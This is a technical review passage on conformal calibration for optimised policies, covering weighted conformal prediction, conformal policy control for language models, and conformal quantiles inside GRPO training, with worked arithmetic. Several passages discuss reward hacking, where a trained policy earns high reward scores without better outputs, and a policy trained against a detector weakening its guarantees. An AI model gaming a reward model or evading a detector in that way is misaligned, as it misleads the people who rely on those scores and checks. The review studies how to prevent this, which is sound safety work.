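Another experiment used far more data, with measurements of how well about 8.6 million variants of the protein shell of adeno-associated virus, which carries genes in gene therapy, packaged their genetic cargo. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on most of the data and kept 10,000 variants for calibration in each of 500 trials. They tested λ from 1 to 7, and a randomised version of the method, designed to give exactly 90% coverage, came very close to 90% at every setting.

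Even with 10,000 calibration labels, the share of infinite prediction sets stayed near zero only up to λ = 4 and exceeded 17% at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues obtained their labelled designs by rejection sampling from 990,000 other measured variants, keeping each with a probability proportional to its likelihood ratio. This yielded several thousand designs at λ = 1 but fewer than ten at λ = 7, where the original variants were almost useless as a sample of what the design procedure produced.

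### Several rounds of optimisation

Developers usually collect labels on the new outputs, update the reward model and train the policy again, so each round depends on all the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to this case.

They start from a general result. Given m + 1 data points in unknown order, the probability that point i came last is the total probability density of all orderings that end in i, divided by the total for all orderings. Using these probabilities as weights gives valid coverage for any joint distribution that has a density. Assuming exchangeability or covariate shift only makes the weights easier to calculate. Without such an assumption, the developer needs to know the full joint density and evaluate it for (m + 1)! orderings, or about 40 million for ten calibration points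 (own arithmetic).

For repeated optimisation, Prinster and colleagues assume that the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same and that the system's probability of choosing each input is known at every round. The unknown label distribution then cancels out of the weights. With 100 initial examples and five rounds, the exact calculation still has about 11.6 billion terms. Including only the last two rounds reduces this to 10,920 (my arithmetic from their formula), but the result is an approximation, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

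One test started with 32 fluorescent proteins and added one newly designed protein in each of five rounds, with λ = 8 and 1,000 repetitions. The approximation based on two rounds kept coverage above the target throughout, while Fannjiang and colleagues' single-round method lost coverage in rounds two to four. With a neural network and ten rounds, including three or four past rounds was enough to maintain coverage, but some intervals were infinite.

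These experiments also kept collecting labels. In the tests with a separate calibration set, a coin flip assigned each newly measured protein to training or calibration, so the calibration set gradually gained examples from the newer distributions. A developer who trains a language model for many rounds but calibrates only on the original policy's outputs gets no such examples (own inference).

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

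Best-of-n also shifts the policy toward high scores, and its likelihood ratio has a simple form. As the quantile formula for best-of-n implies, an output whose score is at quantile u for its prompt becomes n × u^(n − 1) times as likely. The ratio is therefore never more than n. Averaging its logarithm over the selected outputs gives

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 32 this is 3.47 − 0.97, or 2.5 nats.

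This formula is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. Mroueh credits *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) with showing this, and extends the proof to more realistic reward models. The formula is exact if the scores are continuous and each output has its own score. It can be far too high when a prompt has few possible outputs. For example, if the base policy answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, best-of-32 can at most double the probability of the preferred answer. The divergence is then about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 2.5 (own arithmetic).

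### How many labels remain

Unequal weights waste labels, because a few heavily weighted outputs dominate the total. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the wing-noise data, coverage varied about as much with unweighted calibration on a random subset of this size as with weighted calibration on the full set.

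For a large calibration set, the effective sample size after reweighting, as a share of the number of labels, is 1 divided by the average squared likelihood ratio under the base policy. For best-of-n, this average is n²/(2n − 1), which also follows from Mroueh's formula for the chi-squared divergence. The effective share is therefore (2n − 1)/n², or 63/1,024 ≈ 6.2% for n = 32.

For an exponential tilt, the effective share depends on the distribution of the scores. Suppose the scores are standard normal under the base policy on every prompt. Tilting by exp(b × score) then moves their mean from 0 to b, so the KL divergence is b²/2 and the average squared ratio is exp(b²). The effective share is therefore exp(−b²), or exp(−2 × KL), which is 0.7% at 2.5 nats. The table compares the two at the same KL divergence (own derivation and arithmetic).

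| n | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share, best-of-n | Effective share, tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 75% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.2% | 0.0007% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.003% | 0.0000002% |

To match 100 labels collected directly from the new policy, a developer would need about 1,600 base-policy labels for best-of-32 and about 15,000 for the tilted policy at the same divergence. At a divergence of 10 nats, the tilted policy's share is 2 in a billion, which would require about 50 billion labels. Long outputs easily reach such divergences because divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens (own arithmetic).

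The tilted column is so much worse because normally distributed scores have no upper limit, which leaves the likelihood ratio unbounded too. If the scores were spread evenly over a fixed range instead, a tilted policy at 2.5 nats would have an effective share of about 6%, nearly the same as best-of-32 (own derivation). The KL divergence alone doesn't determine the effective share. A developer can estimate the share for a particular policy from the calibration outputs' weights, without any labels, but the estimate will be too high if the calibration set happens to contain none of the outputs with very large ratios.

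For best-of-n, labelling the winners directly requires fewer labels than reweighting, because each label then carries full weight. Reweighting, however, can use one set of labels for every n (own inference).

### Bounds with a chosen confidence

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies weighted guarantees that hold with probability 1 − delta over calibration draws, as in Learn-then-Test. It compares running the weighted method at a stricter level, weighted Learn-then-Test, and rejection sampling. The method that gives the smallest valid sets depends on the likelihood ratio and on where the developer clips it.

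Rejection sampling is the simplest method to follow. If the ratio w never exceeds B, the developer keeps each calibration output with probability w/B. The kept outputs are independent draws from the new policy, so the ordinary binomial test applies. On average, 1/B of the outputs remain. For best-of-32 this is 3.1%, about half the effective share (own derivation).

A bound that depends on B can be very wasteful when a single ratio is large. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere, so such a bound treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller. But that region contains only about 0.05% of the calibration data, and the effective sample size is about 83% of the full set (own arithmetic).

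### Outputs the base policy almost never wrote

Weighting can only use outputs that are in the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the formal condition, absolute continuity, which requires that anything possible under the new distribution was also possible under the old one. A language model that samples from its full distribution meets this condition because it gives every string some probability. Nucleus sampling removes the least likely tokens at each step, which can break the condition because the base policy then gives some outputs zero probability (own inference).

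A very small probability causes almost as much trouble as zero. If scores are again normal, with 1,000 calibration outputs and a policy tilted by 10 nats, the new scores average 4.5. The highest calibration score is typically about 3.2, so roughly 89% of new outputs score above the entire calibration set. A new output with an average score has a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. The calibration weights have an expected total of 1,000, but nearly all of that comes from rare draws with enormous weights, and the total for a typical calibration set is around 100. The new output then makes up more than 99% of the total weight (own arithmetic).

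Tibshirani and colleagues' method places this share at infinity. Once the share exceeds alpha, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. Under the same condition, the acceptance rule rejects the output. The system therefore stops accepting the outputs that the new policy was trained to produce, even if all of them are acceptable.

This failure is safe as long as the ratios are correct, but estimated ratios can hide it. In the wing-noise experiment, random forests estimated a probability of 1 that a point came from the new distribution in about 2% of cases, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues limited the estimated probability to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical problems. This did no visible harm there, but it caps the estimated odds at 99. If an output's true weight is 22,000, such a cap could make the system accept it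 when the correct weight would require rejection (own inference).

A safer way to use a cap is to withhold every output whose known ratio is above B. This limits the remaining weights, and the guarantee still holds because withheld outputs can't add to the joint error. With normally distributed scores and B = 32, this withholds 33% of the outputs of a policy at 2.5 nats and 93% at 10 nats, in both cases the highest-scoring ones (own derivation and arithmetic). Prinster and colleagues instead limited the system's probability of choosing unusual inputs, and found that this kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

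## Conformal policy control: limiting how far the policy may move

A developer who trains on reward scores usually ends up with many candidate policies, such as successive checkpoints, and wants the most optimised one whose error rate is still acceptable. The developer could estimate each candidate's error by reweighting the base policy's labelled outputs, then pick the most optimised candidate with an estimate below alpha, but this favours candidates whose error is underestimated. Suppose ten candidates all have a true error of 7%, alpha is 5%, and each estimate has a 20% chance of falling below 5%. If the estimates were independent, at least one candidate would wrongly pass 89% of the time (own arithmetic). Estimates from the same labels are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

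*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method starts with a safe policy, whose true error is at most alpha, and an optimised policy trained in any way. It uses labelled outputs from the safe policy to set a number, β, that limits how far the system may move from the safe policy towards the optimised one. Weighted conformal prediction, including its extension to feedback covariate shift, gives valid prediction sets for a policy already chosen, but it doesn't cover using those sets to choose the policy.

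### Capping the likelihood ratio

The capped policy gives output y on prompt x a probability proportional to

min(π_opt(y | x), β × π_safe(y | x)).

An output whose likelihood ratio is below β keeps its probability under the optimised policy. Any other output gets β times its probability under the safe policy. These values are then rescaled to sum to 1. If β is no larger than the smallest likelihood ratio, the cap applies to every output and rescaling gives the safe policy. A very large β gives the optimised policy.

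Take a prompt with four possible outputs, of which only D is unacceptable (own example).

| Output | Reward score | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 3 | 16% | 32% | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4% | 28% | 7 |

At β = 1, the four weights are 0.10, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by 0.60 gives D a probability of 6.7%, compared with 4% under the safe policy and 28% under the optimised one.

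Unlike an acceptance threshold, this method returns an output for every prompt, so joint error and selective error both equal the capped policy's error rate (own derivation).

### Searching upward from the safe policy

To calibrate β, the developer tries a grid of values from the smallest up. For each value, every calibration output gets a weight equal to its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. The value passes if

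(total weight of the unacceptable calibration outputs + w_max) / (total weight of all calibration outputs + w_max) ≤ alpha.

Calibration happens before the system draws the new output, so the new output's weight is unknown. The rule therefore uses w_max, the largest weight any output could have, and assumes the new output is unacceptable. The search stops at the first value that fails, and the system uses the last one that passed.

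Suppose alpha is 10% and 100 calibration outputs from the safe policy contain 50 As, 30 Bs, 16 Cs and 4 Ds. The last column of the table shows the left-hand side of the rule, calculated for this report.

| β | Probability of D | Average reward score | Conservative error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (safe policy) | 4.0% | 1.7 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 2.2 | 8.2% |
| 1.38 | 8.2% | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 2.5 | 12.2% |
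| 7 (optimised policy) | 28.0% | 2.8 | 32.7% |

The search stops at a β of about 1.38, where the true error is 8.2%. An operator who knew the exact probabilities could have set β as high as 2. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, the search would stop at about 1.91.

The error doesn't always rise with β. If C were the unacceptable output instead of D, the true error would be 16% under the safe policy, 40% at β = 2 and 32% under the optimised policy. The optimised policy would meet a 35% target, but the search would stop before reaching it (own arithmetic), because the theorem requires every smaller value of β to pass too.

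To sample from the capped policy, the system can draw from the optimised policy and keep each draft with probability min(1, β/likelihood ratio). If it discards a draft, it draws another for the same prompt. At β = 1.38, it always keeps A and B, keeps C 69% of the time and D 20%, and needs about 1.5 drafts per output (own arithmetic). When β is small, drawing from the safe policy is usually more efficient. Neither version requires the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because this happens after training, a developer can change alpha without retraining the model.

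The w_max term limits how far the policy can move with m calibration labels. The weights average 1 under the safe policy, so even if every calibration output is acceptable, w_max can be at most about m × alpha/(1 − alpha). At alpha = 0.05, no output can become more than about 5 times as likely as under the safe policy with 100 labels, or 53 times with 1,000. The KL divergence from the safe policy is at most 1.7 and 4.0 nats, respectively (own derivation and arithmetic).

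For the policy tilted by 10 nats under normally distributed scores, the weighted acceptance rule typically rejected almost everything. With 1,000 error-free labels, the cap would instead settle at a β of about 1.8, giving an average score of 2.3, compared with 0 for the base policy and 4.5 for the tilted one. Drawing from the tilted policy would take about 30 drafts per output (own arithmetic).

### Smoothness in place of monotonicity

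The theorem states that the expected loss of the new output is at most

alpha + max(alpha, B − alpha) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The term ε bounds how much β changes, on average and relative to its own size, when one example in the calibration set is replaced by another.

The proof starts with an oracle that knows the new output's loss and weight. Given the collection of calibration outputs plus the new one, the oracle's β is fixed, and every fixed value up to it has a weighted loss of at most alpha. The actual β is never larger than the oracle's, because the rule uses worst-case values for the new output. In standard conformal risk control, the proof would end at this point, since a safer setting can only lower each loss. In conformal policy control, the actual β also depends on which member of the collection is new, so it can be larger, though still no larger than the oracle's,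 exactly when the new output is a bad one.

Prinster and colleagues close this gap by showing that a small change in β makes only a small change in the policy. If β doubles, the capped weight of each output is multiplied by a number between 1 and 2, and so is the sum of all the weights. No output's probability can therefore more than double or fall by more than half. Multiplying β by any other factor limits the change in the same way. This smoothness follows from the formula for the cap, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how errors vary with β.

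The theorem does not specify how small ε is. In the four-output example, replacing one of the four Ds with an A raises β by 45%, from 1.38 to 2.01. For the 100 calibration outputs plus one more A, ε is about 0.06, so the bound is about 16% instead of the intended 10%. The bound is loose here, because the actual error is 9.8% when averaged over which of the 101 outputs is treated as the new one. With ten times as many outputs in the same proportions, ε falls to about 0.007 and the bound to 10.6% (own derivation and arithmetic).

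A developer can also correct for instability by running the procedure at a lower alpha. To choose that alpha, the developer replaces each calibration loss with 0 and then with B, records how far the setting moves, and lowers alpha until the risk, including any possible excess from instability, stays within the original target. Prinster and colleagues prove this result for thresholds and state that an analogous one would hold for policies.

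### Generalised conformal risk control

The companion result keeps the policy fixed and calibrates a threshold for a loss that can rise or fall as the threshold changes. Standard conformal risk control can fail badly for such losses, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases where its expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum. Generalised conformal risk control starts at the strictest threshold, moves towards more lenient ones, and stops at the first failure. Its expected loss is at most alpha + K × ε, where K limits how fast any loss can change with the threshold, and ε is now the average absolute change in the threshold when one example is replaced.

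The search direction alone is not enough, as a counterexample in the paper shows. It has three loss functions and four thresholds, ordered from lenient to strict. With alpha set to 0.6 and B to 0.9, the losses are:

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Two of the losses form the calibration set and the third belongs to the new example. A threshold passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 3 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.9. When loss 1 is new, all four thresholds pass, so the rule picks threshold 1, where loss 1 is 0.9. When loss 2 is new, it picks threshold 2, and when loss 3 is new, it picks threshold 3. The new loss is 0.9 in every case, which is 1.5 times the target of 0.6.

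Two other 2026 papers address the same problem. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, measures stability by removing one example instead of replacing it, and applies the result to selective error. The loss is alpha for a rejected output, 0 for an accepted output that is acceptable, and 1 for an accepted output that is unacceptable. The average loss is at most alpha exactly when selective error is at most alpha. With 999 calibration examples and alpha = 0.05, if removing one example moves the threshold by up to five ranks on average, the expected loss can exceed alpha by about 1 percentage point. The paper adds the same amount to selective error, but the excess should first be divided by the acceptance rate, which makes it almost 5 points at an acceptance rate of 20% (own derivation and arithmetic).

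*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that, for bounded losses and a fixed grid of G thresholds, the excess is on the order of √(log(G)/m). With G = 200 thresholds and m = 1,000 labels, this is about 7 percentage points before any constant factor (own arithmetic).

### Medical answers with false claims removed

Prinster and colleagues tested the threshold method on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with reference answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered the questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against the reference. The system keeps a claim if its confidence score is above the threshold. They define the false discovery rate as the share of an answer's kept claims that are false. The guarantee applies to the average of this share over answers, not to errors pooled in a batch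 of separate outputs.

As with selective error, a stricter threshold can raise this share. If an answer has one false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and three true ones at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, keeping all four makes the share 25%, and keeping only the first makes it 100%. Before this method, a developer could make the loss monotone by assigning each answer, at every threshold, the highest loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one. This answer would then have a loss of 100% even when the system keeps all four claims (own example).

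Over 25 random splits and targets from 0.5% to 10%, the generalised method held the average share of false claims at or below the target. It also kept at least as many true claims as the monotone version and Learn-then-Test, and often many more. Learn-then-Test tends to keep fewer because its guarantee is stricter.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this success. The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out, so no finite K exists on a continuous range of thresholds. On a fine grid, K can be very large (own derivation). The labels are also weak, because the same model wrote the answers and judged their claims. No policy changed in this experiment, because the answers were already written.

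### Choosing data points at a 20% risk limit

In the second experiment, the controlled policy chose which data to label. A Gaussian process, a regression model that also estimates its own uncertainty, started with 48 labelled records and selected ten more, one at a time. The optimised policy favoured records for which the model's uncertainty was highest. Some records were infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of features, so the policy tended to select them. Prinster and colleagues created this feasibility constraint artificially for three datasets on robot arms, wing noise and medical spending.

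With alpha set to 0.2, the method held the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the model's test error fell, in some cases further than it did without control. Infeasible records had slightly noisier labels in this set-up, which may have helped the cautious policy (own inference).

The calibration set initially had only about ten records, so even with no infeasible choices among them, no record could become more than about 2.5 times as likely as under the safe policy (own arithmetic). In a further test in an appendix, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem with alpha at 0.4, conformal policy control kept violation rates well below the target, while standard constrained optimisation exceeded it at all three sampling temperatures tried.

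### A language model that writes sequences

Only the third main experiment controlled a language model's outputs. The model, a 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, wrote 32-token sequences in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. A synthetic function scored each sequence by how fully it contained four hidden patterns. Sequences with forbidden pairs of neighbouring tokens were infeasible and received no useful score.

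Prinster and colleagues first ran a genetic algorithm, which improves sequences by random mutation and selection, and trained the safe policy on pairs in which the second sequence scored higher. They then optimised the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better output in each pair. They chose DPO because it had often produced infeasible sequences in earlier work.

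Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept it in line with the chosen alpha while scores kept improving. With alpha above 0.6, the final results were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. A 60% limit is reasonable when a failure wastes only one test, but we can infer little from it about how much scores would improve under the 5% limit a developer might want for medical advice. The sequences are also far shorter than most chatbot answers, so their likelihood ratios have less room to grow (own inference).

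### The starting policy, the prompts and the weights

The method needs a safe policy that already meets the target. A threshold can turn a policy with 10% errors into a system with 5% errors by withholding outputs, but the cap cannot do this because its fallback is to return the safe policy's own outputs. The safe policy's error rate should also be comfortably below alpha, because the theorem assumes that the first check always passes. If the true error rate is exactly 5% and alpha is 0.05, a calibration set of 100 passes that check in only 44% of draws (own arithmetic).

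The developer also needs token probabilities from both policies, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. For a model that reasons before answering, the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every possible line of reasoning. Treating the reasoning and answer as one output avoids this sum but makes the likelihood ratios more extreme (own inference).

The cap limits how the policy's answers change but not what users ask, so Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring the prompts for changes and recalibrating if necessary.

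Over several rounds, the exact weights in the theorem again require too much computation. The experiments instead treat all past outputs as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, and estimate w_max from the largest weight in a sample. A sample can miss rare outputs with larger weights, and the theorem does not account for either approximation.

The printed algorithm also rescales the capped policy by a single constant estimated from pooled samples, but the correct constant differs between prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, and both policies answer them identically and without errors. On the other half, the system keeps 20% of the optimised policy's drafts at β = 1, and 30% of the outputs it returns are unacceptable. The system redraws until every prompt has an output, so both halves count equally and the true error is 15%. With a single constant, the hard prompts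 get a fifth of the weight of the easy ones, and the estimated error is 0.2 × 0.3/1.2 = 5%. Estimating a separate constant for each calibration prompt would fix this and would require more sampling but no more labels (own derivation and arithmetic).

Even with exact weights, the guarantee holds only on average over prompts and calibration draws, so an unlucky calibration set can leave β too high until someone recalibrates the system.

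## Conformal calibration inside reinforcement learning

Conformal policy control leaves the training algorithm alone and limits how far the resulting policy may move from a safe one. Two other methods from 2026 use conformal quantiles during training itself. One gives less weight to reward scores that look unreliable, and the other decides how many outputs to sample for each prompt. Both modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of outputs for a prompt, scores them, and calculates an advantage for each:

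advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every output in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Giving less weight to uncertain scores

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* of how one bad score can distort a group. The prompt is a request for a brief, practical tip. One of the four answers is concise and useful, and scores 8. Another is wordy and full of buzzwords, but the reward model scores it 20. The group mean is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets 1.66.

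Their method first trains and calibrates a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty:

1. Train the model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating an output would receive. The median serves as the reward score.
2. For each labelled calibration output, count how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover the true rating, using the narrowest block of each size.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of these counts.

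The remaining steps run during training:

4. Give each new output the narrowest interval that spans this number of gaps.
5. Convert the interval's width into a noise variance, N = (width/z)², where z is 1.645 for alpha = 0.1.
6. Subtract the group's average N from the variance of its scores. The result, kept slightly above zero, is the signal variance S.
7. Use the advantage S/(S + N) × (score − group mean)/√S.

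An output with a wide interval has a large N, so its advantage shrinks. In the example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 11 for the wordy answer and 1 for the other three. The scores have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is 31, which leaves a signal variance of 13. The wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.30, but the useful answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.26 (own arithmetic, with invented noise). The reweighting can't make the useful answer's advantage positive, because the group mean still includes the inflated score of 20.

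The conversion in step 5 also overstates the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a central 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide. Step 5 divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated variance. If the average N exceeds the variance of the scores, S drops almost to zero and the group has almost no effect on training (own derivation).

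### Which outputs the intervals cover

The intervals have the same coverage guarantee as split conformal prediction. Pan and colleagues calibrate once, before reinforcement learning, on 20% of the training data from each of three public datasets. The policy being trained produced none of the outputs in that data, so the guarantee doesn't cover what it writes, and each update can make its outputs differ more from the calibration data.

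The proof also requires the intervals to be nested, so that a larger block always contains the smaller ones. Nesting can fail when ratings cluster around two values, because the narrowest block of three gaps may then lie far from the narrowest block of two (own derivation). A second theorem, about coverage for each individual output, holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, and only if the learned quantiles approach the true ones.

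The experiments compare the intervals with 12 other uncertainty methods to test whether narrow intervals identify accurate scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain, for the half of the test outputs that each method rates as least uncertain.

| Dataset | Random half | Best other method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
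| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Interval width is therefore a useful signal on outputs like those in the datasets. But the results depend only on how the widths rank the outputs. Multiplying every width by ten would leave R² unchanged but would suppress most advantages in training (own inference). The paper doesn't report how often the intervals contained the true rating, even on the original datasets.

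According to its abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without better outputs, but the reported experiments include no reinforcement learning run. The limitations section lists broader tests of this kind as future work and notes that a severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable. The method could even encourage one kind of reward hacking. An output gets the largest advantage if its score is high and its interval is narrow, so training favours the reward model's confident errors (own inference).

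*RewardUQ* (2026) compares how well four reward model designs estimate their own uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, random dropout and a Bayesian final layer. Each predicts the probability that people prefer one output to another, with an upper and a lower bound. For two Qwen3 models tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was below 0.1 for every design. The corresponding error for the bounds was below 0.01, but this measure penalises a bound only when it is on the wrong side of the observed rate. Bounds of 0 and 1 would therefore score perfectly while providing no information (own derivation).

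Ensemble members can also agree on every comparison but give very different scores, because rewards include an arbitrary constant. This difference in scores looks like uncertainty, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero. No design was best across all datasets and model sizes. The study deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it also provides no evidence about calibration on the outputs of a policy trained against the reward model.

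### Detectors that a policy trains against

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, states that conformal failure detection holds for a frozen policy and weakens for a policy trained against the detector. It supports the second claim by citing SAFE, a detector that reads a robot policy's internal activations and uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms. In the survey's more detailed description of SAFE, however, the guarantee fails because the detector is calibrated on some tasks and then used on others, not because a policy is trained against it.

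The survey also notes that robotics researchers have not yet searched for inputs that fool a learned verifier. The claim that training against a detector removes the guarantee is therefore deduced from exchangeability, without measurements to support it. The deduction is correct, but it doesn't establish how much coverage falls.

As a direct test, Wan and colleagues propose labelling outputs from the first and last checkpoints by the same standard and comparing the verifier's errors. For the reward intervals above, about 200 labelled outputs from each checkpoint would be enough to detect a drop in coverage from 90% to 80% about four times in five (own arithmetic).

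### Choosing how many outputs to sample

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal quantiles to save computation. GRPO usually samples the same number of outputs for every prompt, which is often too many for easy prompts and too few for hard ones. C-GRPO stops sampling once the outputs agree sufficiently on an answer. The reward comes from checking the final answer or running unit tests, so the policy doesn't train against a learned score.

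1. Take 200 calibration prompts with known answers and sample 32 outputs for each from the current policy.
2. For the first 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 outputs, compute the conformal score of the correct answer. This is the share of outputs with more common answers, plus a random fraction of the correct answer's own share. If no output is correct, the score is 1.
3. Set alpha to the share of calibration prompts with no correct output among the 32, plus 0.05, within limits of 0.05 and 0.95. (The paper calls this number delta.)
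4. For each of the five sample sizes, take the usual conformal quantile of the scores as the threshold.
5. For each training prompt, sample two outputs and list the answers whose scores are within the threshold. If only one answer remains, stop. Otherwise continue to 4, 8, 16 and 32 outputs.
6. Drop groups in which all rewards are equal, and update the policy on the rest.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 4 every 50 training steps.

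When the threshold is below 1, step 5 amounts to stopping when the most common answer's share of the outputs exceeds the threshold (own derivation). With a threshold of 0.7, six matching answers out of eight are enough to stop. Correct programs rarely match word for word, so the score for code is the position of the first program that passes its tests, divided by the number of programs sampled.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps on each of six benchmarks. By the last step, C-GRPO sampled 49% to 70% fewer outputs per prompt than GRPO with groups of 32. The table gives results on GSM8K. GDRO and Reinforce-Ada are earlier methods that also vary the number of outputs, though GDRO keeps the average at 32.

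| Method | Outputs per prompt | Accuracy of one output | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 32 | 54.8% | 11.7 |
| GRPO, groups of 10 | 10 | 53.1% | 4.2 |
| GDRO | 32 | 56.8% | 11.7 |
| Reinforce-Ada | 14.8 | 55.4% | 5.4 |
| C-GRPO | 10.4 | 57.2% | 3.8 |

Fayyazi and colleagues treat the accuracies as equal because the standard error is 2.5 to 3.5 points. They also trained a stronger mathematics model with three random seeds. It reached 88.9% with 5.8 outputs per prompt, compared with 88.5% with groups of 32 outputs.

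These savings exclude calibration, which generates 6 × 200 × 32 = 38,400 outputs, as many as the whole 300-step run with groups of 32 at four prompts per step (300 × 4 × 32). Counting calibration, C-GRPO generates about 40% more outputs than that run on GSM8K (own arithmetic). It was still faster because calibration in large batches took only a quarter of an hour. With the released code's default batch size, calibration took 36% to 47% of training time in a short check.

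Much of the saving comes from skipping prompts. In the run with the stronger model, 76% of prompts stopped after two outputs. A prompt stops there only if both outputs give the same answer, so they get the same reward and the algorithm drops the group (own derivation). This is sensible if both are correct. But suppose a policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The first two outputs are both wrong 81% of the time, and training may then skip the prompt, although a group of 32 would contain a correct output 97% of the time (own arithmetic). A comparison with a simple rule that stops when the first two answers agree would show how much the conformal thresholds add, but the experiments don't include one.

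### The guarantee on stopping

For a fixed policy and one sample size, the probability that only one answer remains and it is wrong is at most alpha. This bound resembles one on joint error, so the error rate among prompts that stop early can exceed alpha. The bound applies only to the use of computation during training and doesn't certify the finished policy's outputs.

C-GRPO checks up to five sample sizes, so the bound for the complete rule is 5 × alpha. For Qwen on GSM8K, the reported alpha is 0.12, which makes the bound 60%. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that calibrating each size at alpha/5 lowers the bound to alpha, but they didn't do this in the experiments.

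The correction would usually disable early stopping. An alpha of 0.12 implies that 7% of calibration prompts had no correct output, and each of those prompts has a score of 1. A threshold below 1 can therefore cover at most 93% of prompts, but alpha/5 requires 97.6%, so every threshold becomes 1 and the formal rule never stops early. The same happens whenever more than about 1.25% of prompts remain unsolved after 32 outputs (own derivation). The paper acknowledges this problem for weak models.

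### Recalibrating on the same prompts

C-GRPO calibrates on outputs from the current policy, which avoids the mismatch in Pan and colleagues' method. The C-GRPO paper claims that coverage holds separately at each checkpoint, because the policy is frozen while it generates new calibration outputs. The claim is correct for the first calibration but not for later ones, because every calibration uses the same 200 prompts.

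The first thresholds depend on the calibration prompts and determine which training prompts the algorithm samples further and which it drops. The calibration prompts therefore influence the next policy, and freezing that policy doesn't remove their influence. Given the policy, the old calibration prompts are no longer exchangeable with a new prompt, because the new prompt had no part in training.

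A small example shows that the claim can fail (own example). Suppose there are three equally common prompts, the calibration set contains one of them, and alpha is 0.5. The threshold is then that prompt's score, and coverage should be at least 50%. If the first policy scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the three prompts, the threshold identifies the calibration prompt. Suppose training uses this information to produce a policy that scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the other two. Recalibrating on the same prompt gives a threshold of 0, which covers only that prompt. Coverage is therefore 33%, even though the policy is frozen and its outputs are new.

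Fayyazi and colleagues concede that their experiments reuse calibration prompts. They recommend setting alpha on one half of the calibration set and the thresholds on the other, and claim that this split and the correction for multiple tests make the guarantee exact. But the printed algorithm reuses both halves at every checkpoint, so each half has already influenced the policy by the second calibration. Dividing alpha among the checkpoints doesn't fix this, because it works only if the bound at each checkpoint is already valid.

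The loss of coverage is probably small. Before the last of six calibrations, the prompts have affected training only through 25 earlier thresholds and the choices of alpha, and those controlled only how many outputs to sample (own inference). But even a valid calibration applies only to the policy at that checkpoint, and training uses its thresholds for the next 50 steps as the policy changes.

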